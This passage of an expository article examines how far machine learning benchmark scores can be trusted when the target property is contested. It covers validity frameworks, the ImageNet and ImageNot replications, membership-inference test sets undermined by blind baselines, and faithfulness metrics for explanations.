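# How far benchmark scores can be trusted when the measured property is disputed

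## How a disputed property becomes a benchmark score

A benchmark is a dataset or set of tasks paired with a metric, which machine learning researchers use to compare models and methods. The practice took its modern form in the late 1980s. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the American defence research agency DARPA, after paying for years of grand promises about artificial intelligence, turned to concrete problems with public training data and hidden test cases. MNIST, from 1998, is a well-known benchmark of this kind. The model has to name the handwritten digit in a small grey image, and the score is the share of correct answers. Current methods get about 99.87% right. This score needs little interpretation because people agree on what each digit looks like.

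Many newer benchmarks are meant to measure properties such as fairness, harmlessness, reasoning or the faithfulness of an explanation. The property a benchmark's makers say it measures is its target property, which psychologists call a construct. A target property is disputed when competent researchers disagree about its definition. Nobody can look up a chatbot's true harmlessness to check its score, so a figure such as "94% harmless" depends on a series of decisions that another competent team might have made differently.

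### From a concept to a claim

A useful account of those decisions comes from political scientists' work on measuring democracy. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) distinguish four levels, from top to bottom. The first is the background concept, with all the meanings that people attach to it. The second is the systematised concept, the one formulation that a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. The third is indicators, which include any systematic scoring procedure, and the fourth is the scores of individual cases. Researchers also move back up the levels. An odd score, for example, may lead them to change the indicator or the definition.

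Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this scheme to generative AI. They use "systematisation" for the move from a broad concept to a chosen definition. Operationalisation then turns that definition into instruments such as tasks, annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules. A team uses these to score a sample of model outputs, then looks for evidence that the scores mean what it hoped. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often jump from the broad concept straight to the instruments, which makes it hard to know what the instruments measure.

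GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems that Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021. According to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the target is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", the task is to give short free-form answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match with the correct answer. In a problem of this type, a baker might sell 16 rolls a day at 50 cents each and pay a quarter of the takings in rent, and the model has to work out how many dollars are left after five days. A model that outputs 30 gets the point, whether or not its reasoning is sound. Other teams have instead graded the accuracy of the reasoning steps or looked for redundant ones.

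Although the answer to the baker's problem is undisputed, the meaning of mathematical reasoning is not settled. Wallach and colleagues note that education researchers attach several competing meanings to the term, and that benchmark makers start from different ones. The MATH benchmark starts from "problem-solving abilities", and FrontierMath from possible contributions to mathematical research. GSM8K is less affected than it might be because its makers tied the concept closely to the task, describing grade-school problems in basic arithmetic that are useful for probing informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but ask for more clarity where readers extend the result to "logical reasoning".

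Harmlessness has no such anchor, and Bean and colleagues cite it as a typical target with a contested definition. One person will think of insults, another of bomb-making instructions or bad medical advice. Wallach and colleagues work through just one part of it, text that demeans social groups, and even that requires many decisions. The team has to choose the groups (in their example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and define demeaning text. It then draws on linguistics and social psychology to list patterns to look for, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. It counts how often each pattern occurs in an output and adds up the counts. The team must also choose who does the counting, since sociolinguists, members of the groups and paid online workers may well count differently. Some teams give such work to an LLM judge, a language model that grades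 another model's outputs; 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed did so at least in part. The team also needs outputs to score, so it must decide what people will ask the system.

People can object at any of these points. A colleague may notice that the patterns leave out slurs. People with disabilities may say that calling them "inspirational" belongs on the list. Simple addition gives a mild comparison the same weight as a vicious one. An answer key settles an argument about the baker's rolls, but here people can only appeal to the concept, which is what they disagree about.

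*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) divides the claims people draw from a score into claims about a criterion, which one can observe directly, and claims about a construct. Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it will also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook goes only a little beyond that evidence, and anyone with the textbook can check it. Claiming that the system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert goes much further. There is a similar gap between "annotators found two demeaning passages in a thousand outputs" and "this model is harmless".

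### Repeatability, validity and rank correlation

Repeatability is how little a score changes when someone measures the same thing again. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) give the example of Tim Clifford, an experienced New York schoolteacher who received 6 points out of 100 from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that fast, so something other than his teaching probably changed the score.

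A repeatable score can still be wrong. Some health systems in the United States choose patients for extra support with models that predict each patient's future costs. Cost is used as a proxy metric for the need for care, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for something that cannot be observed directly. But Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black.

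The cost model lacks construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the target property. When a property has ground truth, an independently known correct answer, researchers can check the metric against it. Disputed properties seldom have ground truth, so researchers have to look at how different measures relate to one another.

Convergent validity is evidence that measures of the same property agree, and discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different properties agree less. A human count of demeaning passages should correlate strongly with the output of a classifier that looks for the same patterns. It should correlate less with a measure of general hostility, since a model can be rude to everyone without demeaning any group. Wallach and colleagues would worry if the count matched the hostility measure almost perfectly, which would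 suggest that it picks up only hostility. They would also worry if the two were unrelated, because demeaning text is often hostile. They also mention a discriminant problem in mathematics, where scores on some tests correlate with how often particular numbers occur in the training data, even though that frequency should have nothing to do with reasoning.

Agreement between measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending and treats a new arrest as a new offence. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that rely on arrests. That correlation would hide the fault they share, since police arrest some innocent people and miss many offenders.

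When the question is whether two benchmarks agree about a set of models, researchers often compare the order in which they place them. A rank correlation expresses this as a number from -1 to 1. Here is an invented case with five models:

| Model | Score on X | Rank on X | Score on Y | Rank on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 1 | 61 | 2 |
| B | 88 | 2 | 64 | 1 |
| C | 81 | 3 | 50 | 3 |
| D | 74 | 4 | 33 | 5 |
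| E | 60 | 5 | 41 | 4 |

The usual version, Spearman's rho, equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties, where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Four of the models shift by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Rho would be −1 if Y reversed the order of X, and 0 if Y only moved A from first to last.

The two benchmarks have different winners despite a rho of 0.8, and every model scores between 19 and 41 points lower on Y, a difference that rho doesn't measure. With only five models, 8 of the 120 possible orders give a rho of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce agreement this strong about one time in fifteen.

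### The chain of inferences from a score

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument and ask what else has to be true before a score supports a conclusion. They write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement (M) and certain assumptions (A) together imply the inference (I). Large conclusions break down into smaller inferences, each with its own conditions.

Generalisation is the inference from a model's error on the test items to its error on new items of the same kind. For a model f and n test items with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, the measured error is the average (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ is the metric's penalty for each answer. It is used to estimate the expected error, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over the whole population from which the items came. The estimate is good if the test items are independent of the model (nobody trained on them,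 for instance), are drawn independently from that one population, and are numerous enough. For a model that answers 80% of 1,000 items correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points either way; with 100 items it is about 8. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. For GSM8K, the weak point is the items' independence of the model. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign that the original questions were in the training data.

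Extrapolation means using a model's score on one benchmark to infer how it would perform on other relevant benchmarks. This requires that performance hold up across related problems and data, and that scores on one metric be informative about scores on other sensible metrics. Extrapolation can fail for AIME, an American mathematics contest. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues warn that results on such problems would not predict performance when the numbers are larger.

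Conceptualisation is the step from benchmark scores to the task as people understand it, for example from scores on labelled photographs to image classification in general. It requires a test problem that captures the essential aspects of the task, data that represent the range of cases belonging to it, and a metric that reflects what it means to do the task well. Conceptualisation depends mainly on argument about meaning, whereas experiments can supply most of the evidence for extrapolation. For the abstract capabilities that people ascribe to language models, Freiesleben and Zezulka also require a theory that spells out the capability and relates it to others, and test data that sample the behaviour the theory links to it. They concede that decades of research on human cognition show how hard these conditions are to meet.

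A dispute about what to measure causes most of its problems at conceptualisation. A team can collect thousands of fresh, well-sampled outputs and estimate very precisely how many demeaning passages to expect in the next thousand, but better statistics will not settle whether that count has much to do with harm. An agreed definition, in turn, does not protect a benchmark from leaked test questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the whole chain of inferences to a bridge that one failed span can bring down. They also allow each inference to concern a model's rank instead of its error. Their study of the image benchmark ImageNet suggests that these more modest claims can hold where claims about absolute scores do not.

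### Three sources of disagreement

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) separates three possible reasons why two benchmarks with the same target might rank the same models differently. These reasons call for different responses.

Benchmark makers may define the same property differently. Some researchers define fairness as treating similar people similarly, while others define it as treating groups, such as men and women, similarly. A system can satisfy a group definition and still treat individual members of those groups unfairly. Researchers usually conduct this debate in equations, but Jacobs and Wallach argue that it is about values, specifically how much the experience of individuals should count. More data about either metric cannot answer that question.

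People may also share a concept that leaves choices open. An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it accurately represents the model's behaviour. Suppose an explanation highlights three words in a film review as the reason a model classed it as positive. One test deletes the three words and checks whether the model's confidence drops. Another keeps only those words and checks whether the confidence holds up. If the review contains plenty of other praise, the explanation may fail the first test and pass the second. Both tests compare the explanation with the model's behaviour, but the first checks whether the highlighted words were necessary and the second whether they were sufficient. Shanklin and colleagues think most disagreement about faithfulness is of this kind and want to choose between the options according to the explanation's intended use.

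Finally, people may agree completely on what to measure and differ only because of measurement errors. For example, two groups of annotators may apply the same definition of demeaning text to the same outputs and reach different totals. Training the annotators better or comparing their totals with other measures can reduce the difference.

The boundary between defining a property and measuring it is not always sharp. A test that removes features from an input has to put something in their place, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that this choice may belong to the definition in one setting and to the measuring procedure in another. Adcock and Collier treat disputes over the definition as important but separate from validity. To judge whether Mexico before 2000 deserves 5 out of 10 for democracy, they would first settle on a definition of democracy and then ask whether the indicator captures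 it. Wallach and colleagues treat both steps as questions of validity, and they want people without technical training, including those a system may harm, to join the debate about the concept. In Adcock and Collier's usage, a harmlessness benchmark can be valid for its makers and useless to someone who defines harmlessness differently, so calling it "valid" conveys little to a reader who doesn't know the definition.

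Some concepts are permanently disputed in this way. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called them essentially contested, meaning that people broadly understand why the concept matters but keep disagreeing about what it looks like in practice. Gallie's criteria include that the rival parties recognise the concept as contested and that an original exemplar anchors its meaning. Democracy is a standard example, and "triangle" is an example of an uncontested concept. Jacobs and Wallach count fairness among the essentially contested concepts. They do not conclude that it can't be measured, but ask anyone who measures it to state which understanding the metric reflects. That choice has limits, and Adcock and Collier point out that a researcher who strays too far from a word's established meanings risks being dismissed or misunderstood.

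### How common disputed targets are

In the broadest count, Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 articles that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models. Of these articles, 78.2% defined the property they meant to measure, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Contested definitions therefore account for about 37% of all the benchmarks reviewed (0.782 × 0.478), although summaries often give 47.8% as the share of all benchmarks, as Bean and colleagues do in their own recommendations.

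That 37% excludes benchmarks whose makers gave no definition, and some of those also have disputed targets. The raw tally in the appendix lists 225 entries as contested, 203 as widely agreed and 27 as not defined. The contested share there is about half, probably because the reviewers also judged targets that an article had left undefined.

These figures are too imprecise to support conclusions that depend on the decimals. A second reviewer repeated the coding for 46 articles, and the average agreement over 30 questions was a kappa of .524, where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was lower on the questions that matter here, at .317 for whether the target was contested and .073 for whether the article defined its target at all. On the definition question, the two experts gave the same answer for 54% of the articles, while coin tosses would match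 for 50%. It still seems safe to say that disputed targets are common, at somewhere between a third and a half of the sample. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Practitioners also disagree about how well narrower tasks are defined. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked 46 practitioners, most of them academics, to rate from 1 to 6 how clearly and consistently their field defines eight standard language tasks. Machine translation had the highest average, at 5.26. The lowest averages were for sentiment analysis (4.28), which means sorting texts by the feeling they express, and natural language inference (3.93), which means determining whether one sentence follows from another. Individual ratings for both ranged from 2 to 6. Respondents also tended to think better of the benchmarks for tasks they considered well defined,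 although Subramonian and colleagues caution that respondents may not have separated the two judgements.

The survey recorded how clear the definitions seemed to respondents but did not compare the definitions they had in mind. Two people who are sure of incompatible definitions would both give a high mark, so the averages may understate the disagreement. Definitions also change, sometimes because of a benchmark. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that SQuAD, a popular test from 2016, changed what many practitioners understood by question answering, from open-ended search for information to reading a passage and answering questions about it.

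## What fails and what holds when the target is agreed

Benchmarks can fail in many ways even when people agree on what they should measure. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) reviewed 107 papers critiquing evaluation in particular subfields, including computer vision, recommender systems and reinforcement learning, and found much the same faults across them. Internal failures arise within a single benchmark and mean that a reported improvement is not real even on that dataset and metric. In an external failure, the improvement is real but does not carry over to other benchmarks or to the task people care about. Because the review collects critiques, it can show which faults recur but not what share of published results they affect.

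### Faults within a single benchmark

Many reported advances disappear once someone tunes the older method properly. In recommender systems, researchers found that a well-tuned version of matrix factorisation, a simple method that predicts ratings from a few hidden factors, outperformed all the newer methods they compared. In information retrieval, a non-neural method from 2004 outperformed every neural approach developed up to 2019. Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, which inflates the apparent gain.

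Leakage means information about the test answers reaches the model during training. CIFAR-100 is a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, and about 10% of its test images have duplicates in the training set. When researchers removed the duplicates, some models' performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms.

Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of a model. BLEU, a standard metric for machine translation, counts how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Small choices, such as whether to convert the text to lower case, can together change a BLEU score by as much as 1.8 points. On one translation leaderboard, first and second place were 0.14 points apart, so these choices could change a score by almost 13 times that gap. In reinforcement learning, the best of three implementations of the same algorithm earned an average reward of nearly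 2,000 on a simulated running task, while another earned 500.

The studies that Liao and colleagues cite found that years of test-set reuse caused little or no overfitting on MNIST, ImageNet, SQuAD and more than 100 Kaggle competitions. This is surprising because researchers try many versions of a model on the same test items and keep the one with the highest score, so the model is no longer independent of the items. Most of the evidence comes from classification, and benchmarks that require a numerical prediction may be more vulnerable.

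### Results that do not transfer

A model can get the right answers for the wrong reason. Classifiers trained to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays scored well, but they had learned to detect chest drains, which are a treatment for the condition and appeared in most of the positive training images. When researchers filtered out the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20% on clinically relevant groups of patients. Similarly, in a benchmark of questions about pictures, a program that always answered "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a..." was right 87% of the time.

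In other cases the metric is the problem. Most people in machine translation accept human judgement as the better standard and use BLEU because it is fast and cheap, but BLEU sometimes ranks translation systems differently than human judges do. The data can also differ between the benchmark and the place where the model is used. A model that diagnoses pneumonia well from one hospital's X-rays may fail at another hospital with different equipment and patients.

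Testing on several datasets can guard against external failures. Liao and colleagues checked 103 randomly sampled benchmarking papers from four large conferences and found an average of 4.1 datasets and 2.2 metrics per paper. More than 65% of the papers used three datasets or fewer, so readers often have little evidence about whether results transfer.

### The recreated ImageNet

The most thorough test of which results hold up when researchers repeat a benchmark used ImageNet. In ImageNet, a model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, and its score is the share it gets right. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, chose a similar upload period, and hired online workers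 to check the labels under the original instructions. Then they ran existing models on the new images. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
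| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress in the field. The ranking of the models barely changed. The models that swapped places at the top had started only 0.4 points apart, and their new accuracies are the same when rounded to one decimal place.

To find the cause of the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. Let L_S be a model's error on the original test set S, and L_D its expected error over the population D from which S came. L_S′ and L_D′ are the same quantities for the new test set. Then

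L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The adaptivity gap, L_S − L_D, grows if researchers have tuned their models to the particular images in the old test set. The distribution gap, L_D − L_D′, reflects any systematic difference between the two populations of images. The random sampling error, L_D′ − L_S′, is very unlikely to exceed one or two points with 10,000 images.

Later models' advantage over earlier ones grew slightly on the new images. Adaptivity should have shrunk it, because the later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old images. Across all the models, the new accuracy is roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model ten points better on the old test set was about eleven points better on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten classes, the factor was 1.69. That leaves the distribution gap as the explanation.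 Recht and colleagues could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, which suggests that their selection had let in slightly harder photographs. So even a careful replication, with an undisputed target and a documented procedure, failed to reproduce the scores.

The models' scores on the original test set ranged from 21% to 83%, and a 20-point difference will remain after almost any change of images. The near-perfect order is therefore weaker evidence that the ranking of two models half a point apart would hold.

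### The argument that rankings are enough

The recreated test set also shared much with the original, including its source, categories and labelling method, and the models had all learned from ImageNet's own training images. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) argue that these similarities, rather than any real advantage of the better models, could explain why rankings held up in earlier replications. They therefore built a dataset that matches ImageNet in size (1,000 categories with 1,000 images each) but differs in almost everything else. Its categories are deliberately arbitrary and do not overlap with ImageNet's. Its images come from a huge web crawl, from which a program chose those whose captions resembled the dictionary definition of the category. No human checked the labels.

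Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine well-known model designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), and trained them from scratch on the new data. Since they knew which ranking would confirm the earlier results, they fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every design the same budget. The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ran from about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.57 to 0.85 on ImageNet, but the relative gains were nearly identical. The best design scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both datasets, and the correlation between the two sets of relative scores was 0.99.

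Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, uses such results to defend benchmarks in general in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts nearly all the criticisms, including that benchmarks invite gaming and that their scores do not carry over from one dataset to another. But he thinks the critics misjudge the purpose of a benchmark, which is mainly to show researchers whether a new method is better than the previous one. Absolute scores are unreliable for this because they shift with small changes in the images, whereas the order of the models has held up under new images, new categories and careless labels. Hardt calls these rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. If the field had spent the 2010s competing on ImageNot, it would probably have identified the same designs as improvements.

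Bad labels need not change a ranking. Suppose a fraction e of the test labels is random, spread evenly over 1,000 categories. A model whose true accuracy is a will then score about (1 − e)a + e/1,000. This score rises with a, so the better model still ranks higher. With e at 0.3, true accuracies of 0.57 and 0.85 become scores of about 0.40 and 0.60. These are close to the ImageNot figures, but the comparison is only an illustration, because ImageNot also has more varied photographs and noisy training labels. According to theoretical work described in the institute's research summary, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a benchmark maker who wants a good ranking from unreliable annotators should collect one label for each of many items instead of several labels for fewer items.

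The arithmetic assumes that the errors are unrelated to the models. If one model's mistakes match those in the labels, that model gains an undeserved advantage that more data will not remove. Salaudeen and Hardt therefore defend benchmarks only as tools for advancing research, and warn against assuming that the result holds for other uses, such as measuring a model's capabilities.

### Where the order weakens

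Rankings are less reliable among the best models. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected better labels for ImageNet and rescored the models. For the weaker half of the models, accuracy on the new labels rose almost linearly with accuracy on the old ones. The relationship was weaker among the best models, several of which agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. Once models are more accurate than the original labels, a higher score on those labels may only mean that a model has learned to repeat their errors.

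The order of models may also fail to carry over to practical tasks. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt evaluated models trained on ImageNet, with accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six datasets collected to solve practical problems, such as identifying images from wildlife cameras or satellites. On several of these datasets, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results. Liao and colleagues report a similar finding for chest X-rays. Training on ImageNet first helped, but the models with the highest ImageNet scores were not likely to do better on the X-rays.

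These results are compatible with ImageNot because the experiments differ. Salaudeen and Hardt trained each design from scratch on a large and varied set of web images, while Fang and colleagues tested whether models already trained on ImageNet helped with specialised images. Together they support the fairly narrow conclusion that clearly different designs rank in the same order across large collections of everyday photographs. A hospital choosing between two leading models would still need to test them on its own X-rays.

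Language models are also harder to compare, as Hardt acknowledges, because each company trains on its own mixture of web text, whereas everyone in the ImageNet era trained on the same data. A weaker model may rank higher because it has seen more material resembling the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) illustrates the problem with two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. Models ranked differently on the two when tested directly, but the rankings became much more consistent after each model had practised on the task through reinforcement learning. Familiarity with the task had therefore caused part of the disagreement. Most outsiders cannot apply this remedy to a closed commercial system because it requires access to the model for further training.

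Hardt also points out that benchmarks for language models often combine many tasks into one ranking. Adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models, even though the top models themselves haven't changed. The more diverse the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

### An exact target with misleading results

Membership inference is the problem of deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It can help detect the use of copyrighted books or show whether a model has already seen test questions. The target is clear because a text x is a member if it is in the set of training texts D, and a non-member otherwise.

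A method for doing this is called an attack, because the subject grew out of privacy research. The simplest attack works because training makes a model better at predicting the texts it has seen. The attacker feeds in a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates the loss, −(1/n) Σ log p(tₖ | t₁, ..., tₖ₋₁), where p is the probability the model gives to each token given the ones before it. A low loss suggests that the text is a member of the training set. Newer attacks refine this idea, such as Min-K%, which uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities.

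The usual score for an attack is the AUC, which is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen member as more likely to be a member than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Some researchers instead report the share of members an attack correctly identifies while mislabeling at most 1% or 5% of non-members.

A sound experiment would split a collection of texts at random, train a model on one part and test whether the attack can tell the two parts apart. But training a large language model for this costs too much, and many companies keep their training data secret, so researchers assembled test sets after the models had come out. For WikiMIA, Weijia Shi and colleagues took Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as likely members of the training data and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Their Min-K% attack reached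 an AUC of 0.74 against LLaMA-30B, and 0.88 on a similar set of books against GPT-3. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) count at least ten more attacks evaluated on this type of data.

### The blind baseline

The two groups of Wikipedia pages differ in more than membership. A page that mentions an event in 2023 cannot have been in the training data of a model from 2022, and anyone can work that out without querying the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) turned this observation into a test in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. Their blind baselines look only at the texts, so on a fair test set they should do no better than guessing. They serve as negative controls, because a better score reveals a flaw in the test set.

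One of Das and colleagues' baselines extracts every date from a passage and classes the passage as a member if the latest date falls before 2023. On WikiMIA, this caught 52.3% of members at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. For another baseline, they trained a simple classifier on the word counts of 80% of the passages and tested it on the rest, where it caught 94.7% of members. They repeated the exercise on seven other test sets, sometimes with a third method that picks out a few telltale words or phrases. All figures in the table are percentages.

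| Test set | Measure | Guessing | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false alarms | 5 | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| BookMIA | AUC | 50 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 50 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 50 | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 1 | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
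| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 1 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 1 | 18.8 | 55.1 |

Some of the margins are tiny, and the comparison is not quite even, since the word-based baselines learned from labelled members and non-members while many attacks have no such examples. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the baselines winning, because an attack with access to the model should clearly outperform a method that ignores it, and none of these did.

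Careful matching often failed to remove the problem. The Gutenberg test set drew both groups from books published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg changed the standard text it adds to each book between the two collections. Differences as small as a link ending in ".html" instead of ".htm" were enough to separate many members from non-members. Even without any formatting, the baseline identified 16.6% of members with a 1% false alarm rate. In the closest pair of months in the arXiv data, papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase from one conference's template.

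In concurrent work, Meeus and colleagues reached AUCs of 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on BookMIA with word counts alone. The flawed datasets they examined included books and papers that Meeus and others had collected for an earlier attack. Das and colleagues conclude that the existing evaluations provide no evidence about whether models leak their training data. The attacks may have detected some real traces of training, but their scores on these test sets cannot separate such traces from differences in date and wording. The flaws also affected other work, because researchers had used the same data to judge methods for hiding or removing training texts.

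### Results on controlled test sets

Some open models come with training and test sets that their makers split at random. The Pile, a large public text collection, is split this way, and Meeus and colleagues found that using word counts to tell the two sets apart gave AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55, about as good as guessing. They then ran established attacks and five newer ones against Pythia, a model trained on the Pile, using a version of the split without the most heavily overlapping texts. None of the attacks did significantly better than chance.

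Random splitting has its own problem, because text on the web is full of copies. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's held-out Wikipedia articles also occur in the training data, and for GitHub code the overlap is 76.9%. The model has therefore largely seen many of the "non-members", so a failed attack does not prove that training left no trace. Removing these texts is also risky, because those that remain may be unusual. When researchers discarded every non-member with more than 20% overlap, word counts could distinguish the remaining non-members from training texts with an AUC of 0.73 for research papers and 0.86 for code.

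Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built the most careful test set so far in *OLMo-Detect*. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models with fully public training data, so they could verify which texts were in that data (members) and which were not (non-members). They first removed non-members that shared too many 13-word sequences with the training data. Then they searched for members that matched the remaining non-members in length and word frequencies, and in date and quality where they had that information. On this test set, a word-count baseline had an average AUC of 0.50 and stayed within 0.02 of that in every domain.

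Attacks on this test set work, but not well. The 15 attacks that need no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.58. The best of them, Zlib, reached 0.68, as did the best of three attacks that learn from labelled examples. Zlib is one of the oldest and simplest attacks. It adjusts the model's loss for how easily a standard compression program can shrink the text.

Detection was much easier for mathematics problems from purpose-built collections. The more effective attacks averaged 0.86 on these and 0.59 on everything else. On GSM8K problems, the five best attacks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 against the newer OLMo 3 models. Membership inference can therefore be quite accurate on this type of data despite the low overall average, which matters for spotting leaked test questions.

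### Why the order held in one case and not in the other

Flawed data changed the ranking of attacks as well as their scores. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, had the best published result on WikiMIA. On the controlled data it averaged 0.56, well below the 0.66 of Min-K%. The two tests used different language models, so the flawed data may not account for the whole reversal. Shi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping their non-members and replacing the matched members with randomly chosen ones. The models and the definition of membership stayed the same. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of the simple loss attack rose by 0.29, while that of Zlib fell by 0.31.

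ImageNot's carelessly assigned labels made the task harder for every design, and no design was especially able to exploit them. In the membership data, attacks could also score well by picking up on dates and wording, and some happened to do this more than others. Whether stable rankings are a good defence of a benchmark therefore depends on the kind of error it contains. Agreement about the target doesn't reveal the kind of error, and it doesn't guarantee representative test items or a fair baseline.

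Agreement on what counts as a member provides a way to settle arguments about a benchmark. Everyone then accepts that a blind baseline, a method that never uses the model, should score 0.5 on a fair test. If it scores 0.99, that is evidence of a fault in the test set, and its makers cannot explain it away by defining membership differently. Near-copies are an exception. Someone worried about copyright may want to count a lightly edited version of a training text as a member, while the formal definition excludes it, and a blind baseline cannot settle which definition is right.

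## Rival definitions of a faithful explanation

Researchers use many different metrics to measure whether an explanation matches a model's behaviour, some of which can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They can check a disputed membership attack against the list of training texts, but they have no comparable set of known correct explanations to settle which ranking is right. This matters to a doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, or to a developer looking for the feature that misled a model.

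### Attributions and rationales

A feature attribution gives each feature of an input a number for its importance. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the input's features, which may be the words of a review, the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan application. For d features, the attribution is a list of numbers, φ = (φ₁, ..., φ_d). With images, researchers usually display it as a heat map called a saliency map. A rationale picks out a set of features R as important without giving them numbers. Keeping only the k features with the highest numbers turns any attribution into a rationale.

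There are dozens of ways to compute an attribution. Word omission deletes one word at a time and records how far the model's confidence falls. LIME runs the model on altered versions of the input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each feature. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Because explanations can differ this much, developers need a way to choose between them, and many use faithfulness metrics.

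### Three formulas and a reversal

Let s(x) be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the class it chose for input x. Shanklin and colleagues start from three established metrics.

Infidelity treats an attribution as a prediction of how the score will change. The evaluator draws a change I from some distribution μ, subtracts it from the input, and compares the predicted drop in the score with the actual one:

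INFD(φ) = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²], with I drawn from μ.

A perfect attribution has an infidelity of 0. The other two metrics apply to rationales and put numbers on the two film-review tests described earlier. If x^R is the input with only the features in R, and x^∖R is the input without them, then

SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(x^R) and COMP(R) = s(x) − s(x^∖R).

Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only the rationale remains, so a low value is good, although the name suggests the opposite. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the rationale is removed, so a high value is good.

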